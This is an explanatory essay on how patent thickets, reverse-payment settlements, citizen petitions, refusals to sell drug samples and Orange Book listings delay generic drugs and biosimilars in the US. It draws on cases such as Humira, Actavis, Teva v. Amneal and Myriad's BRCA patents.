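Biosimilars, which are close copies of drugs made in living cells, fall under a different law, the Biologics Price Competition and Innovation Act. The FDA cannot approve one until 12 years after the original's first sale, regardless of patents. After that, a patent suit does not trigger a stay as it does for generics, so the biosimilar's maker can start selling while the case continues. If it loses, it may owe the incumbent's lost profits, which can run to billions of dollars. The maker also gets no reward for being the first to challenge a patent.

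A company developing a biosimilar also knows less about the patents it faces than a generic drug maker does. The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Pricing and the Law* explains that makers of biological drugs need not give the FDA any patent information when they apply for approval. The original drug's maker and the biosimilar developer may instead exchange patent lists and arguments privately, in a procedure that lawyers call the patent dance. *Paucity of intellectual property rights information in the US biologics system* found that by December 2023 the FDA's public register showed patents for only 8 of the 13 drugs that had approved biosimilars.

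### Why many weak patents can stop a strong challenger

An entrant has to defeat or avoid every patent that covers its product. If there are 20 patents and the entrant has an independent 90% chance of defeating each, its chance of defeating them all is 0.9^20, or about 12%. There is therefore about an 88% chance that at least one patent survives, even though each would probably fail in court.

Treating the patents as independent is unrealistic, though. Many patents in a thicket descend from one original application through follow-up filings called continuations, which reuse its description of the invention. An old publication that makes one of them obvious may well make the others obvious too, and a judge who reads a technical term narrowly in one patent will probably read it the same way in the next. If the 20 patents formed four families, and the challenger won or lost against each family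 as a whole, its chance of beating all 20 would be 0.9 to the fourth power, or 66%. If a single argument decided all 20, the chance would be 90%.

Weaknesses shared across patents improve a challenger's odds more than they reduce its legal costs, because it must still answer every patent. *Anatomy of a Biosimilar Patent Litigation* (2025), from the Association for Accessible Medicines, the trade body of American generic and biosimilar makers, puts the average cost of litigation at roughly $3 million per patent. Challenging a patent at the patent office costs less. *Patent Settlements Are Necessary to Help Combat Patent Thickets*, also from the association, cites research finding that challengers pay $774,000 on average to contest a patent there, while a duplicative patent may cost as little as $25,000 to obtain. At those rates, twenty such patents would cost the incumbent $500,000 and the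 entrant about $15.5 million. The association's members pay these bills and so have reason to emphasize them, but the imbalance would remain even if the estimates were far off. The cost of obtaining one more patent is negligible compared with the $800 million that a year's delay is worth in the earlier example.

Phone and chip makers hold more patents than any drug company. *The Innovation/Access Tradeoff, Part 1000* explains that technology firms need one another's patents to make a product, so they build up their own to bargain with. A drug company, by contrast, usually has all the patents it needs to sell its drug, so it does not need a licence from a generic maker.

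Only 17% of the patents that companies asserted against American biosimilars between 2010 and August 2020 dated from before the original drug's approval. Most of the asserted patents covered manufacturing processes or preparations. *Comparison of Uptake and Prices of Biosimilars* found more biosimilars on sale in Germany and Switzerland than in the United States, though all three had approved them at comparable rates. This suggests an obstacle after safety review, and patent disputes and settlements are one possible cause, according to the study.

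### Humira

The patents on Humira, an injected treatment for rheumatoid arthritis and other immune diseases, are probably the best-documented thicket, because Congress obtained internal papers from the drug's maker, AbbVie. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Drug Pricing Investigation* (2021) reports that Humira brought in $16.1 billion in the United States in 2020. Its list price had risen from $522 a syringe in 2003 to $2,984. Even after discounts, the price more than doubled between 2009 and 2018.

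AbbVie's original patent on Humira expired at the end of 2016. A federal appeals court counted 132 additional patents, the last of which expires in 2034. The committee counted 257 by including applications, and put the last expiry in 2037. About 90% of the applications were filed after Humira went on sale, and nearly half were filed in 2014 or later. One internal presentation on "enhancements" to the drug listed "raise barriers to competitor ability to replicate" as an objective.

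In February 2014, AbbVie's executives expected three to five biosimilars of Humira to reach the American market by early 2017, but none did. Amgen, the first company to settle, agreed in September 2017 to wait until 31 January 2023, and eight others accepted later dates. They also agreed to pay AbbVie royalties. In Europe, biosimilars went on sale in October 2018 and cut the price by as much as 80%. In 2019, Humira sales fell by 31% outside the United States but rose by 8.6% within it.

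The committee's Democratic staff wrote their report as a case against AbbVie, but they used the company's own forecasts. One implied that earlier competition would have saved American buyers at least $19 billion between 2016 and 2023. In another, from December 2017, AbbVie expected the patents to hold off biosimilars until 2022. On those figures, the patents that AbbVie added after 2014 may account for most of the delay, and the settlement terms for perhaps a year. AbbVie's chief executive instead compared the entry date with the last patent's expiry, telling senators that competitors would enter "literally 10 years before the last patent expires", as the Center for Biosimilars reported.

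Health plans that had paid for Humira sued AbbVie under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. They argued that the company had unlawfully built a monopoly out of weak patents and that its settlements divided the market like a cartel. The Seventh Circuit appeals court rejected both claims in *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. AbbVie Inc* (2022).

Judge Frank Easterbrook asked, "But what's wrong with having lots of patents?" The law sets no limit, and Thomas Edison held 1,093. Courts presume that every granted patent is valid, and the health plans had not offered to prove all 132 invalid. The Constitution also protects people who petition the government, and a patent application is a petition. A baseless petition can break antitrust law, but the patent office had granted these applications. When competitors asked the office to reconsider some of the patents, it took up five. It found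 three invalid, and AbbVie withdrew the other two. The office declined to review 13 more, and AbbVie won on others. Nobody asked it to review the many remaining patents.

The court saw the settlements as an ordinary compromise, since they let competitors enter before the last patents expired and AbbVie paid them nothing. The health plans argued that early entry in Europe was a payment for late entry in America. Easterbrook answered that two lawful settlements do not add up to an unlawful one, or "0 + 0 = 0". Some competitors would have entered Europe anyway, because after 2018 AbbVie claimed patent protection there for only three of the nine diseases that Humira treats. Three of the companies that agreed to enter the American market in 2023 apparently had no plans to sell in Europe.

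The ruling is easier to defend on the settlements than on the thicket. It treats each patent separately, as patent law does, and leaves the companies being sued to challenge its validity. But a thicket is effective because of the number of patents in it, and those companies had settled because challenging every patent was too slow and risky. As a result, no court ever decided whether most of the patents were valid.

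### The arithmetic of a reverse payment

The deal the health plans alleged was a reverse payment. In the earlier example, a copy cuts the incumbent's yearly profit from $1 billion to $200 million, earns the copier $100 million and saves buyers $700 million. Suppose the patent has ten years to run and a 40% chance of surviving in court, with no legal costs or interest.

| | Incumbent | Copier | Buyers' saving |
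|---|---|---|---|
| Fight in court (average result) | $5.2 billion | $0.6 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Settle without payment, entry after 4 years | $5.2 billion | $0.6 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Settle with a $1 billion payment, entry after 9 years | $8.2 billion | $1.1 billion | $0.7 billion |

Without a payment, the generic maker will reject any entry date later than four years and the incumbent will reject any earlier one, because each would do better in court. The date therefore reflects the strength of the patent. With a payment, the two can agree on almost any date before the patent expires. If they agree on entry after nine years, any payment between $500 million and $4 billion leaves both better off than a trial, and buyers lose $3.5 billion. An incumbent that was certain its patent would hold up in court would have no reason to pay more than it saved in legal fees.

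The 180-day reward partly explains why the next generic maker does not simply step in when the first challenger settles. The first challenger can keep its exclusive period, and later generics must wait until its product has been on the market for 180 days. The incumbent can therefore hold back all of them by paying one company.

### From the FTC's study to *Actavis*

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, has reviewed these settlements since 2004, when companies had to start filing them. Its staff study *Pay-for-Delay* (2010) covered 218 final settlements through 2009. In 66 of them, the brand company compensated the generic maker, and the generic maker delayed its entry. The number of such deals rose from zero in 2004, when an appeals court had recently ruled them illegal, to 19 in 2009, after other courts had allowed them. Of the 66, 51 involved the first challenger.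 The other 152 settlements did not combine compensation and delayed entry, which weakens the claim that companies cannot settle unless the brand company pays the challenger.

Deals with compensation kept generics out for a sales-weighted average of nearly 17 months longer than deals without it. That comparison could be misleading if companies tended to pay when their patents were stronger or had longer to run. Stronger patents seem unlikely to explain the difference, though, because a company with a strong patent has less reason to pay.

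*FTC v. Actavis*, which reached the Supreme Court in 2013, concerned AndroGel, a testosterone gel whose patent ran until 2021. Its maker, Solvay, had settled with three generic companies in 2006. One of them, Actavis, agreed to keep its generic off the market until August 2015 and to promote AndroGel to urologists. Solvay agreed to pay Actavis between $19 million and $30 million a year for nine years, and to pay the other two companies $12 million and $60 million. The companies said the money was for services, which the FTC said were worth little. A lower court had dismissed the case because the deal let Actavis enter the market before the patent expired.

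The Supreme Court revived the case by five votes to three. It held that a payment to delay a generic drug can break antitrust law even before the patent expires. A large unexplained payment can indicate that the patent is weak, so a judge need not decide whether the patent is valid. But the court did not presume such deals illegal. Plaintiffs must show that each one does more harm than good to competition, under a broad test called the rule of reason. This makes the cases slow and expensive.

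Plain cash deals seem to have become rarer. In 2015, the maker of the sleep-disorder drug Provigil agreed to make $1.2 billion available to buyers after paying about $300 million to four generic makers and their associates. By 2016, the FTC counted fewer possible pay-for-delay settlements than at any time in 15 years. In 2017, only three of the 20 agreements with explicit compensation exceeded $7 million, an amount treated as saved legal fees.

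Feldman thinks companies have mostly moved to payments that are harder to see. A brand company can promise not to sell its own unbranded version during the challenger's 180 days of exclusivity, which saves the challenger from losing up to 45% of its revenue in that period. Courts eventually accepted that this promise can count as a payment, and no settlement filed in 2017 contained such a promise. But 80% of that year's settlements contained an acceleration clause, which lets the generic company that settled enter the market early if another generic enters first. The clause makes trying to enter first less rewarding for other generic companies. It may also bring prices down sooner if one succeeds, and judges have disagreed about whether it harms competition.

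Lawyers also disagree about how the Humira ruling affected *Actavis*. A column from Competition Policy International (2022) says the ruling took the law "back to 2012" by leaving antitrust no role within the scope of a patent. In *Seventh Circuit Affirms Denial of Claims Brought Against AbbVie*, the law firm Wilson Sonsini reads it as the first appellate decision to apply *Actavis* to biosimilars. Both readings are possible because the court used the *Actavis* test but took a narrow view of what counts as a payment.

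### What delay costs, and compared with what

Estimates of what these settlements cost or save disagree by hundreds of billions of dollars, and even about whether the public gains or loses.

| Estimate | Who paid for it | Entry date it compares with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (2010) | US government | Settlements without payment | Cost of $3.5 billion a year |
| Feldman (2022) | In part, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation | End of the 30-month stay, or expiry of the main protections | Cost of $6.2 billion to $37.1 billion a year |
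| IQVIA Institute (2025) | Generic makers' trade association | Expiry of the last relevant patent | Saving of $422.9 billion in total |

FTC staff estimated that one year's settlements with payments to delay generic drugs would cost buyers $3.5 billion in lost savings. They started from $90 billion in yearly sales of drugs whose patents faced a challenge. They assumed that 15% of these would settle in a year and that 24% of the settlements would include a payment, which left $3.2 billion in affected sales. They then multiplied that figure by the roughly 77% that generics save buyers once the market matures, and by the 1.42 years of extra delay. Other plausible assumptions gave estimates from $0.6 billion to $7.5 billion.

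Feldman used the prescription claims of a million people on Medicare to calculate what delays had cost for 12 drugs with known deals, then scaled the average up to the whole population and to an estimated 138 drugs. For the highest estimate, Feldman counted the delay from the end of the 30-month stay, assuming that every generic would have launched then and stayed on the market. For the lowest, Feldman used the FTC's figure of 17 months and counted only 73% of the cost, because generic makers won 73% of the challenges that courts decided between 1992 and 2002. Twelve drugs are a small sample for estimating a national total. Their deals also attracted enough attention for researchers to find them, so these drugs may have larger sales than the other 126.

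IQVIA Institute's *Assessment of the Impact of Settlements* (2025) covers 84 drugs whose makers had settled patent disputes and whose copies came out on or before patent expiry. The copies entered the market an average of 64 months before the last patent expired, with a median of 56 months. Savings were much more skewed, with a mean of $5.0 billion per drug and a median of $516 million. One drug accounts for about a quarter of the total. Some of the savings are projected, since the institute extended 2023's savings forward to the year each patent would have expired.

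Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Humira's competitors entered in 2023, which was 11 years before its last patent expires in 2034 but six years later than AbbVie forecast in 2014. In the hypothetical example, the paid settlement lets the generic enter after nine years of a ten-year patent. That is a gain of one year by IQVIA's method, a loss of five years compared with the average court result, and a loss of six and a half years by Feldman's highest-cost method if the stay has just begun.

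IQVIA's comparison assumes that every patent would have survived a challenge, which is hard to reconcile with the generic makers' own complaint that many of the patents should never have been granted. The assumption is more plausible for a large thicket, where a challenger may have little chance of getting past every patent. But the study pools settlements with and without payments, so it cannot show what effect the payments have. The FTC's comparison is the most useful for that purpose because its baseline is what similar companies agreed to without payments.

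Generic makers also argue against restricting settlements, and their argument deserves weight because they are the entrants here. Karst (2025), in *New Report on Patent Litigation Settlements Says that they are Critically Necessary*, contends that generic companies will challenge fewer patents if the law restricts settlements. Challengers do value the option to settle. But Feldman notes that the total number of settlements more than doubled over the years in which *Actavis* made payments riskier, so restricting payments does not seem to have deterred companies from settling.

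### Do the extra years pay for research?

Drug companies answer that high prices for a limited time pay for new medicines. Estimates of the cost of developing a drug, including failures, run from $161 million to $2.6 billion, and a company that faced copies at a twentieth of its price from the first day would never recover that cost. Patients also continue to benefit after the patents expire. *Patents and Drug Pricing* (2025), published in the patent lawyers' magazine Landslide, gives the example of Lipitor, a cholesterol drug that was the best-selling medicine in history when its main patents expired in 2011. Its price then fell rapidly, and its active ingredient is now the country's most prescribed drug. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Carver cited a study which found that, by 2021, new drugs had cured 284,580 people on Medicaid, the public insurance for poorer Americans,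 of hepatitis C.

Patent holders also face some competition before any copy arrives. According to Johnson & Johnson's *America's intellectual property system* (2025), the first drug in a new class faces a branded competitor within that class after 2.5 years on average. This competition does not always restrain prices. Humira's main competitor was Amgen's Enbrel, and the House committee found that the two drugs' makers repeatedly raised prices by nearly identical amounts.

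This is a strong case for the first patent on a drug, but a weaker one for the hundredth. Follow-up research can produce a less painful injection or a treatment for another disease, which merits some reward. AbbVie reported spending $5.19 billion on Humira research from 2009 to 2018, about 4.2% of the drug's worldwide revenue. But a late patent extension is an expensive way to encourage the original invention. Suppose a company deciding whether to develop a drug discounts future income at 10% a year. An extra $800 million in 20 years is worth about $120 million to it today. Buyers would lose $700 million that year, worth about $390 million today at a public discount rate of 3%, so they would pay more than three dollars for each dollar of incentive. This result depends on investors being less patient than the public, and the gap would disappear if both used the same rate.

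### Reform bills, patent-office rules and AI

Several bills before Congress in 2025 addressed the number of patents on a drug. The ETHIC Act would let a company assert only one patent from each thicket (Senator Welch's office, *ETHIC Act One Pager*, 2025). It targets the use of terminal disclaimers. When an examiner finds that an application covers an obvious variant of a patent the company already holds, the company can still get a second patent by promising that it will expire with the first. The second patent doesn't extend the company's protection, but it gives a challenger one more patent to defeat.

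In September 2024, for example, a court refused to block Amgen's biosimilar of Eylea, an eye drug made by Regeneron, because Regeneron's patent required a separate buffer and Amgen's product had none. A month later, Regeneron applied for a continuation patent that did not mention a buffer. The examiner rejected it as an obvious variant, and Regeneron filed a terminal disclaimer. The patent issued on 17 June 2025, and Regeneron sued Amgen the same day.

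Another bill, the Affordable Prescriptions for Patients Act, would cap the patents asserted against a biosimilar at 20 in some circumstances. By the earlier calculation, a challenger facing 20 patents would still have only a 12% chance of defeating them all. Humira's 132 patents came from 20 original applications, so limiting AbbVie to one patent from each would also leave about 20, and AbbVie would naturally pick the strongest. The challenger would mainly save time and money. At $3 million a patent, the cost of fighting them all would fall from about $400 million to $60 million, which might make a trial worth the risk.

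The generic makers support limits on asserted patents but oppose the Preserve Access to Affordable Generics and Biosimilars Act, which would presume that settlements with payments harm competition. California passed a similar law in 2019, and a court has blocked its enforcement for now. Generic makers are usually the entrants, but they side with the incumbents on this issue because both profit from reverse payments.

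The patent office could do some of this without Congress, but its recent proposals have been inconsistent. In 2024 it proposed that if one patent was invalidated, others tied to it by terminal disclaimer would become unenforceable, but it withdrew the proposal that December. In October 2025 it proposed to narrow the type of review that had struck down three of Humira's patents. A company that wanted a review would have to give up similar arguments in court, and the office would refuse to review claims that had already survived a challenge elsewhere. Patent holders welcome the certainty, but the reviews, which are the cheapest way to challenge a patent, would lose much of their value to challengers. In a letter of 5 December 2025, quoted in the campaign email *They Said It! Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers Urge Administration to Support Crackdown*, members of both parties urged the Commerce Department,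 which oversees the patent office, to make addressing thickets a priority.

AI could help either side. A company could use language models to draft patent applications describing hundreds of variations on its own drug. AI search can also find the old publication that proves a variation obvious. In October 2025 the patent office began a trial in which software searches for earlier inventions and sends the applicant a list of up to ten documents before an examiner starts work. Good evidence on how these tools affect drug thickets is still lacking. Cheaper drafting may change little, since $25,000 a patent never seriously restrained a company like AbbVie. Cheaper searching could matter more if examiners use it to refuse weak patents at the start, because once a patent has issued, a challenger that finds the decisive document still has to pay for the case.

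## Using safety procedures to hold back generic drugs

Even when no patent blocks it, a generic maker needs samples of the original drug for its tests and FDA approval for its copy. Brand companies can interfere with both by petitioning the agency about safety, refusing to sell samples of risky drugs, and registering patents that automatically delay approval. These tactics are hard to stop because some of the safety concerns are genuine.

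### Citizen petitions

Anyone can file a citizen petition asking the FDA to take or refrain from an action, such as adding a warning to a label or rejecting an application. The agency created this procedure in the 1970s. Feldman, Frondorf and colleagues write in *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (2017) that its supporters hoped public participation would keep industries from capturing their regulators. But brand companies file most petitions against pending generics, as Carrier notes in *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* (2018). The petitioners usually ask for more tests or dispute that the generic is bioequivalent.

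A petition does the most damage when it arrives late in the FDA's review of a generic. Suppose the review takes 48 months and answering a petition takes five. If the petition arrives in month 10, the agency can answer it during the review without delaying approval. If it arrives in month 46, and the FDA won't approve the drug until it has answered, approval slips to month 51. The incumbent then gets three more months without a competitor, even if the petition fails.

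Mylan, which sold the EpiPen, an injector for severe allergic reactions, petitioned against Teva's version in January 2015. Teva had applied for approval in 2008 and produced detailed drawings and instructions in 2010, in a patent case against Mylan's manufacturing partner. Carrier infers that Mylan waited more than four years to object.

Congress tried to prevent such delays in 2007 by adding section 505(q) to the federal drug law. It forbids the FDA to delay a generic because of a petition unless the delay is necessary to protect public health. The FDA originally had 180 days to answer a petition, but Congress cut this to 150 in 2012. Petitioners must certify when they first learned of the problem. The FDA may also dismiss a petition if its primary purpose is delay and it raises no valid issue on its face.

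Feldman and colleagues reviewed 1,790 petitions from 2000 to 2012 and judged that 249 could have delayed a generic. The number of such petitions rose from 2 in 2000 to 28 in 2012. Among the 158 for which they could find the date the FDA approved the generic, companies filed 21% in the last six months before approval, more than in any other six-month period. The 2007 law did not change this habit, since 46% of the petitions filed after it came within a year of approval.

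Late filing alone does not prove bad faith. A company has little reason to pay for a technical critique of an application that may never succeed, so an honest objector might also wait to file. The sample also omits generics that the FDA never approved, because they do not appear in the agency's public records. If a petition exposed a flaw that kept a generic from being approved, the study would probably have missed that case.

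According to Carrier, the FDA denied 92% of the 505(q) petitions filed between 2011 and 2015, and 98% of those filed within six months of the expiry of a patent or other exclusive right. The FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* gives a lower denial rate. Of the 265 petitions resolved by September 2023, the agency had denied 71%, granted 4% and partly granted 22%. Partial grants seem to explain most of the difference, since the FDA's table for fiscal years 2011 to 2015 shows outright denials of 69%, or 93% if partial grants count as denials. About a quarter of the 265 petitions therefore succeeded at least in part, though a company can win a minor point and lose the one that would have blocked the generic.

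The delay the petitions cause is harder to measure. The FDA reported only ten delayed approvals between 2008 and 2015, but Carrier points out that the agency does not count a delay if it answers the petition by the deadline. The FDA also sometimes denies a petition and approves the generic on the same day. The approval may have been waiting for that answer. Or the FDA may have had its answer ready and held it back so that the brand company could not challenge it in court before the approval, in which case the petition caused no delay.

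Petitions have since become much rarer. The FDA resolved 28 of them in fiscal year 2017 and three in 2023. In 2019 the agency issued new guidance, *Citizen Petitions and Petitions for Stay of Action Subject to Section 505(q)*, and it said it would refer petitions meant mainly for delay to the FTC. Part of the fall may come from how petitions are classified, because the guidance applies section 505(q) only when the target date for deciding on a competing application falls within the 150 days. Still, the FDA received just four such petitions in fiscal 2023, when it approved 782 generic applications, so few drugs now face last-minute petitions. The deadline also means the FDA must put these petitions ahead of others that may raise more serious safety concerns.

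### A weak petition and a better one

In November 2021, Par petitioned against a generic version of Vasostrict, its injection for dangerously low blood pressure. Par argued that the pH of the generic, made by Eagle, would drift upward in storage and could make the product unstable. Pink Sheet's *FDA Slams Citizen Petition* describes the FDA's unusually harsh reply. The agency wrote that Par had offered no evidence of a drift and had not addressed the findings of a court that had recently rejected the same argument in a patent case. Nine days before the FDA replied, Par's lawyer had argued in a letter that the court never saw data on batches at the upper end of Eagle's permitted range.

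The FDA told Par that its petition appeared to be mainly for delay and that it would refer the matter to the FTC. This was apparently the first time the agency had given delay as a ground for denial. It approved Eagle's generic the same day, 37 days after Par had filed. Vasostrict brought in more than $780 million in 2020, according to Endpoints News' *FDA seeks FTC action after rejecting petition to block first generics*, so 37 days of sales were worth about $79 million. But the FDA's *Fifteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* states that petitions delayed no approvals in the year it covered, which would mean, if correct, that Par gained nothing from its petition.

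Biovail, which made the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL, had a better argument when it petitioned the FDA in December 2005 to refuse generic versions unless their makers supplied more evidence of bioequivalence. Impax Laboratories (2006), which wanted to sell one of these generics, told the agency that the petition was "objectively baseless". The FDA approved Impax's 300 mg tablet based on studies of the 150 mg tablet. Its guidance allowed this at the time because the higher dose carried a greater risk of seizures.

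A 2007 review found Impax's generic, Budeprion, acceptable, according to RAPS's *FDA Withdraws Approval for Impax's Budeprion*. But in October 2012 the FDA announced in *Bupropion Hydrochloride Extended-Release 300 mg Bioequivalence Studies* that new data showed the tablet was not therapeutically equivalent to Wellbutrin XL. Impax and its distributor stopped shipping it. Gaffney's *FDA Formally Withdraws Approval for Second Generic Version of Popular Antidepressant* (2014) reports that the FDA later withdrew approval of a second company's 300 mg generic for a similar reason.

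This does not prove that the tests Biovail wanted would have caught the problem. Like Par, Biovail clearly stood to profit from delay. But further evidence could have settled its objection, and under the earlier five-question test, that matters more than who gains. An official who dismissed the petition because of Biovail's motive would have overlooked a weakness in how the FDA tested these drugs.

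### Why petitions rarely break antitrust law

The constitutional right to petition the government, which helped AbbVie in the Humira case, also shields most citizen petitions from antitrust law. This protection is called the *Noerr-Pennington doctrine*, after Supreme Court cases from 1961 and 1965. The 1961 case, which established the protection, involved railways that had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt truckers. The Court ruled that trying to influence the government does not violate antitrust law, even if the aim is to destroy a competitor.

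The doctrine does not protect a sham. In *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), the Supreme Court set a two-part test for lawsuits, which courts have also applied to petitions:

1. The claim must be objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable person could realistically expect it to succeed.
2. The person who brought it must have meant to hurt a competitor through the process itself, whatever the outcome.

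A court considers motive only if the claim was baseless. Emails showing that a company filed a petition purely to gain five months don't matter if a reasonable scientist could have made the same argument.

Proving that a petition was baseless is difficult in a field as technical as bioequivalence, where a large company can usually find an expert to support its view. A denial doesn't prove it, because reasonable claims often fail. Drug buyers sued over Biovail's petition and related patent suits, alleging that they were shams, and lost. The test also doesn't account for how small a chance of success can make a petition worthwhile for a brand company. Vasostrict brought in about $2 million a day, so a petition with a 5% chance of success would easily have been worth its cost, and a court might well find that a 5% chance made it reasonable. A plaintiff that proves a sham must also show that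 the petition delayed the generic, which is hard to do from the FDA's records.

Section 505(q) has a similar weakness, because its test for dismissing a petition also requires both an improper motive and a lack of merit. The FDA has called this standard "extremely difficult to meet", and Carrier reported in 2018 that the agency had never used the power.

Between 2006 and 2012, ViroPharma made 24 citizen petitions and 22 other filings, including three lawsuits, about generic versions of its antibiotic Vancocin. The FTC alleged that the filings lacked clinical data and had cost buyers hundreds of millions of dollars. ViroPharma asked for stricter tests of the generic than its own drug had faced, according to Center for Biosimilars' *FTC Ready to Work Closely With FDA on Abuse of Citizen Petitions*, and it kept filing after a panel of experts rejected its arguments. Some courts apply a looser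 test to a series of filings like this and ask whether the company filed without regard to merit. The FTC sued in 2017, but a judge dismissed the case without reaching that question, because the conduct had ended almost five years earlier and the FTC had not shown that the company was about to break the law.

A strict test makes sense because a patients' group or a worried doctor may also lose a petition, and neither would file one if losing could lead to an antitrust suit for triple damages. Carrier's proposal avoids the question of motive by requiring companies to file within a year of learning about a problem, with waivers for unusual cases. That rule would probably have barred Mylan's EpiPen petition but not Par's, because Par said its information first became public at a trial four months before it filed.

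### Refusing to sell samples

A generic maker usually has to test its copy against the original drug to prove bioequivalence, so it needs a supply of the original. It can buy most drugs from a wholesaler. But some are so dangerous that the FDA requires a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety programme that may restrict who can prescribe, dispense or receive the drug. The FDA requires one for thalidomide, which returned to the market in 1998 despite the risk of birth defects.

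The Congressional Research Service's *The CREATES Act of 2019 and Lowering Drug Prices* explains that brand companies cited these programmes as a reason to refuse samples to generic makers. In 2014 Mylan sued Celgene, the maker of thalidomide, over such a refusal, and the companies settled in 2019. A company can also restrict distribution without a safety programme. Turing did so with Daraprim, an old drug for a parasitic infection, whose price it raised from $13.50 to $750 a tablet in 2015.

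Noerr-Pennington protects petitioning the government, so it does not cover a refusal to sell. But American antitrust law seldom forces a company to supply its competitors, and a suit can take years. A federal judge did rule against Turing's founder, Martin Shkreli, in 2022, seven years after the price rise.

Congress created a more direct remedy in December 2019 with the CREATES Act, which lets a generic or biosimilar developer sue for samples. As Arent Fox's *Congress CREATES a New Action to Combat Drug Approval Delays* explains, the developer must show that the brand company would not sell it enough of the drug on commercially reasonable terms. If the drug has a restrictive safety programme, the developer must first get the FDA's authorisation to receive the drug. The brand company has some defences, and Morgan Lewis' *Congress to Pharma Hand Over Those Samples* (2020) notes an exemption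 for many drugs in short supply.

A developer that wins gets a court order for the samples and its legal costs. If the brand company had no legitimate business reason to delay, the court can also make it pay up to all the revenue it earned from the drug during the delay. In the earlier example, a year without copies was worth $800 million to a company that made a profit of $1 billion. Its revenue must have been more than $1 billion, so the maximum penalty would exceed what it gained from the delay. The Act also lets the FDA, rather than the incumbent, decide whether a generic maker can handle a dangerous drug safely.

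Citeline's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline* reports that the agency has granted 60 authorisations and refused only two since the Act. Developers with poor safety plans may not have applied, but the figures suggest that safety seldom justified a flat refusal to sell. They do not show how many generics reached patients sooner. Cox, a lawyer, complains in *CREATES Act unfairly tips the scales to generics* that there is almost no information on how many requests companies make or how long they wait for samples. A shortage of lawsuits would not show whether the Act works either, because the threat of a large penalty may be enough to make companies sell.

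### Device patents in the Orange Book

The FDA does not check whether a patent belongs in the Orange Book, yet a prompt lawsuit over any listed patent triggers the 30-month stay. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, has recognised that this gives companies "significant incentives" to list patents improperly, according to Crowell & Moring's *Only Drugs Allowed*.

Inhalers give companies many opportunities to hold back generics, because a company can put an old drug in a new device. Arnold Ventures' *Anticompetitive Behaviors*, a brief from a philanthropy that campaigns for lower drug prices, cites a study of inhalers approved between 1986 and 2020. Only one of the inhalers contained an ingredient that worked in a new way, and more than half of the patents covered devices.

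In November 2023, the FTC began disputing such listings, starting with more than 100 patents on inhalers, injectors and other products. Under the FDA's rules, if a company reaffirms that its listing is correct, the FDA leaves the patent in the register. A court therefore had to decide whether device patents belonged there.

That case concerned ProAir HFA, Teva's inhaler for the asthma drug albuterol. Teva had listed nine unexpired patents in the register, and it sued after Amneal applied to sell a generic. Sterne Kessler's *Teva Branded Pharm. Prods. R&D, Inc. v. Amneal Pharms. of New York* explains that Amneal asked the court to remove five of them because they covered only parts of the inhaler, such as its dose counter. The Federal Circuit ruled for Amneal in December 2024. OINDPnews' *Appeals court upholds ruling requiring delisting of Teva ProAir HFA device patents* (2024) reports that,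 under the ruling, a patent belongs in the register only if it covers the active ingredient, because the FDA could not have approved the inhaler as a drug without that ingredient.

Teva's position had some basis. The FDA approves an inhaler and its contents as a single product, and companies had asked the agency since the 2000s whether device patents belonged in the Orange Book without getting a clear answer. But the court refused to rehear the case in March 2025. Law360's *Teva Branded Pharmaceutical Products R&D, Inc. v. Amneal Pharmaceuticals of New York* reported that days later the court also refused to suspend the order while Teva sought Supreme Court review. The FTC kept up its campaign after a change of administration. At the FTC's *Listening Sessions on Lowering Americans' Drug Prices Through Competition* (2025), its chairman said the agency had recently disputed more than 200 listings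 on 17 brand drugs.

Removing a patent from the Orange Book ends the automatic stay, but the patent remains valid. Teva can still sue over the dose counter, but it would have to persuade a judge to block the generic. Amneal has also brought five antitrust counterclaims over the listings and what it calls sham litigation, according to Cooley's *Teva v. Amneal Ruling Interprets Orange Book Listing Statute* (2025). The claims about the listings may be easier to win than a claim about a citizen petition. A federal court held in 2002 that listing a patent is not petitioning, because the FDA simply records what the company submits.

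## Diagnostic tests: patents, private data and bans on new suppliers

Patents can keep out rival diagnostic tests as well as rival drugs. For about 15 years, Myriad Genetics, a company in Utah, used patents on two genes to keep nearly every other American laboratory from testing for inherited breast cancer risk. After it lost the patents, its private records of patients' results still gave it an advantage. Optometrists used state law to fight an online competitor. Clinical laboratories fought the FDA over safety review of their own tests, not to keep out a rival.

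### Myriad and the BRCA patents

Harmful mutations in the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 give a woman a 50% to 80% risk of breast cancer, compared with 12% to 13% for the average American woman, and a 20% to 50% risk of ovarian cancer. These figures come from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics, Inc.* (2013). A woman who knows she carries such a mutation can have more frequent scans, or surgery to remove her breasts or ovaries before cancer develops.

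Myriad worked out the exact location and sequence of both genes in the 1990s and patented them. One of its claims covered any isolated stretch of at least 15 DNA letters from BRCA1, a gene about 80,000 letters long. Reading a gene requires isolating parts of it, so other laboratories could hardly run the test without infringing.

The University of Pennsylvania's genetics laboratory was already offering BRCA tests. Myriad wrote to the laboratory and to Harry Ostrer, a New York researcher who sent it patients' samples, and the laboratory agreed to stop. *Sorry you asked?* (Cook-Deegan, Geary and colleagues, 2024) reports that letters like these and two lawsuits had removed Myriad's commercial competitors in the United States by 1998. Myriad's price rose from $2,400 to about $4,100 by 2013, although sequencing was becoming much cheaper. By 2015 a laboratory could read an entire human genome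 for about $1,200.

Myriad defended its patents much as drug companies do, arguing that the search for the genes had been long and expensive and that the patent office had been granting gene patents for decades. FORCE, a group for people with inherited cancer risk, told the patent office that Myriad's exclusive rights stifled research, made results harder to interpret and kept the price high. *Constructing narratives of heroism and villainy* accepts that these problems were linked to the patents but points out that patents do not inherently lead to such behaviour. Myriad could have licensed other laboratories and collected royalties.

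On 13 June 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent a natural stretch of DNA merely by isolating it. Myriad's discovery was important, but the company had not created the DNA. The Court allowed patents on complementary DNA, a synthetic version that leaves out the parts of a gene that do not code for protein.

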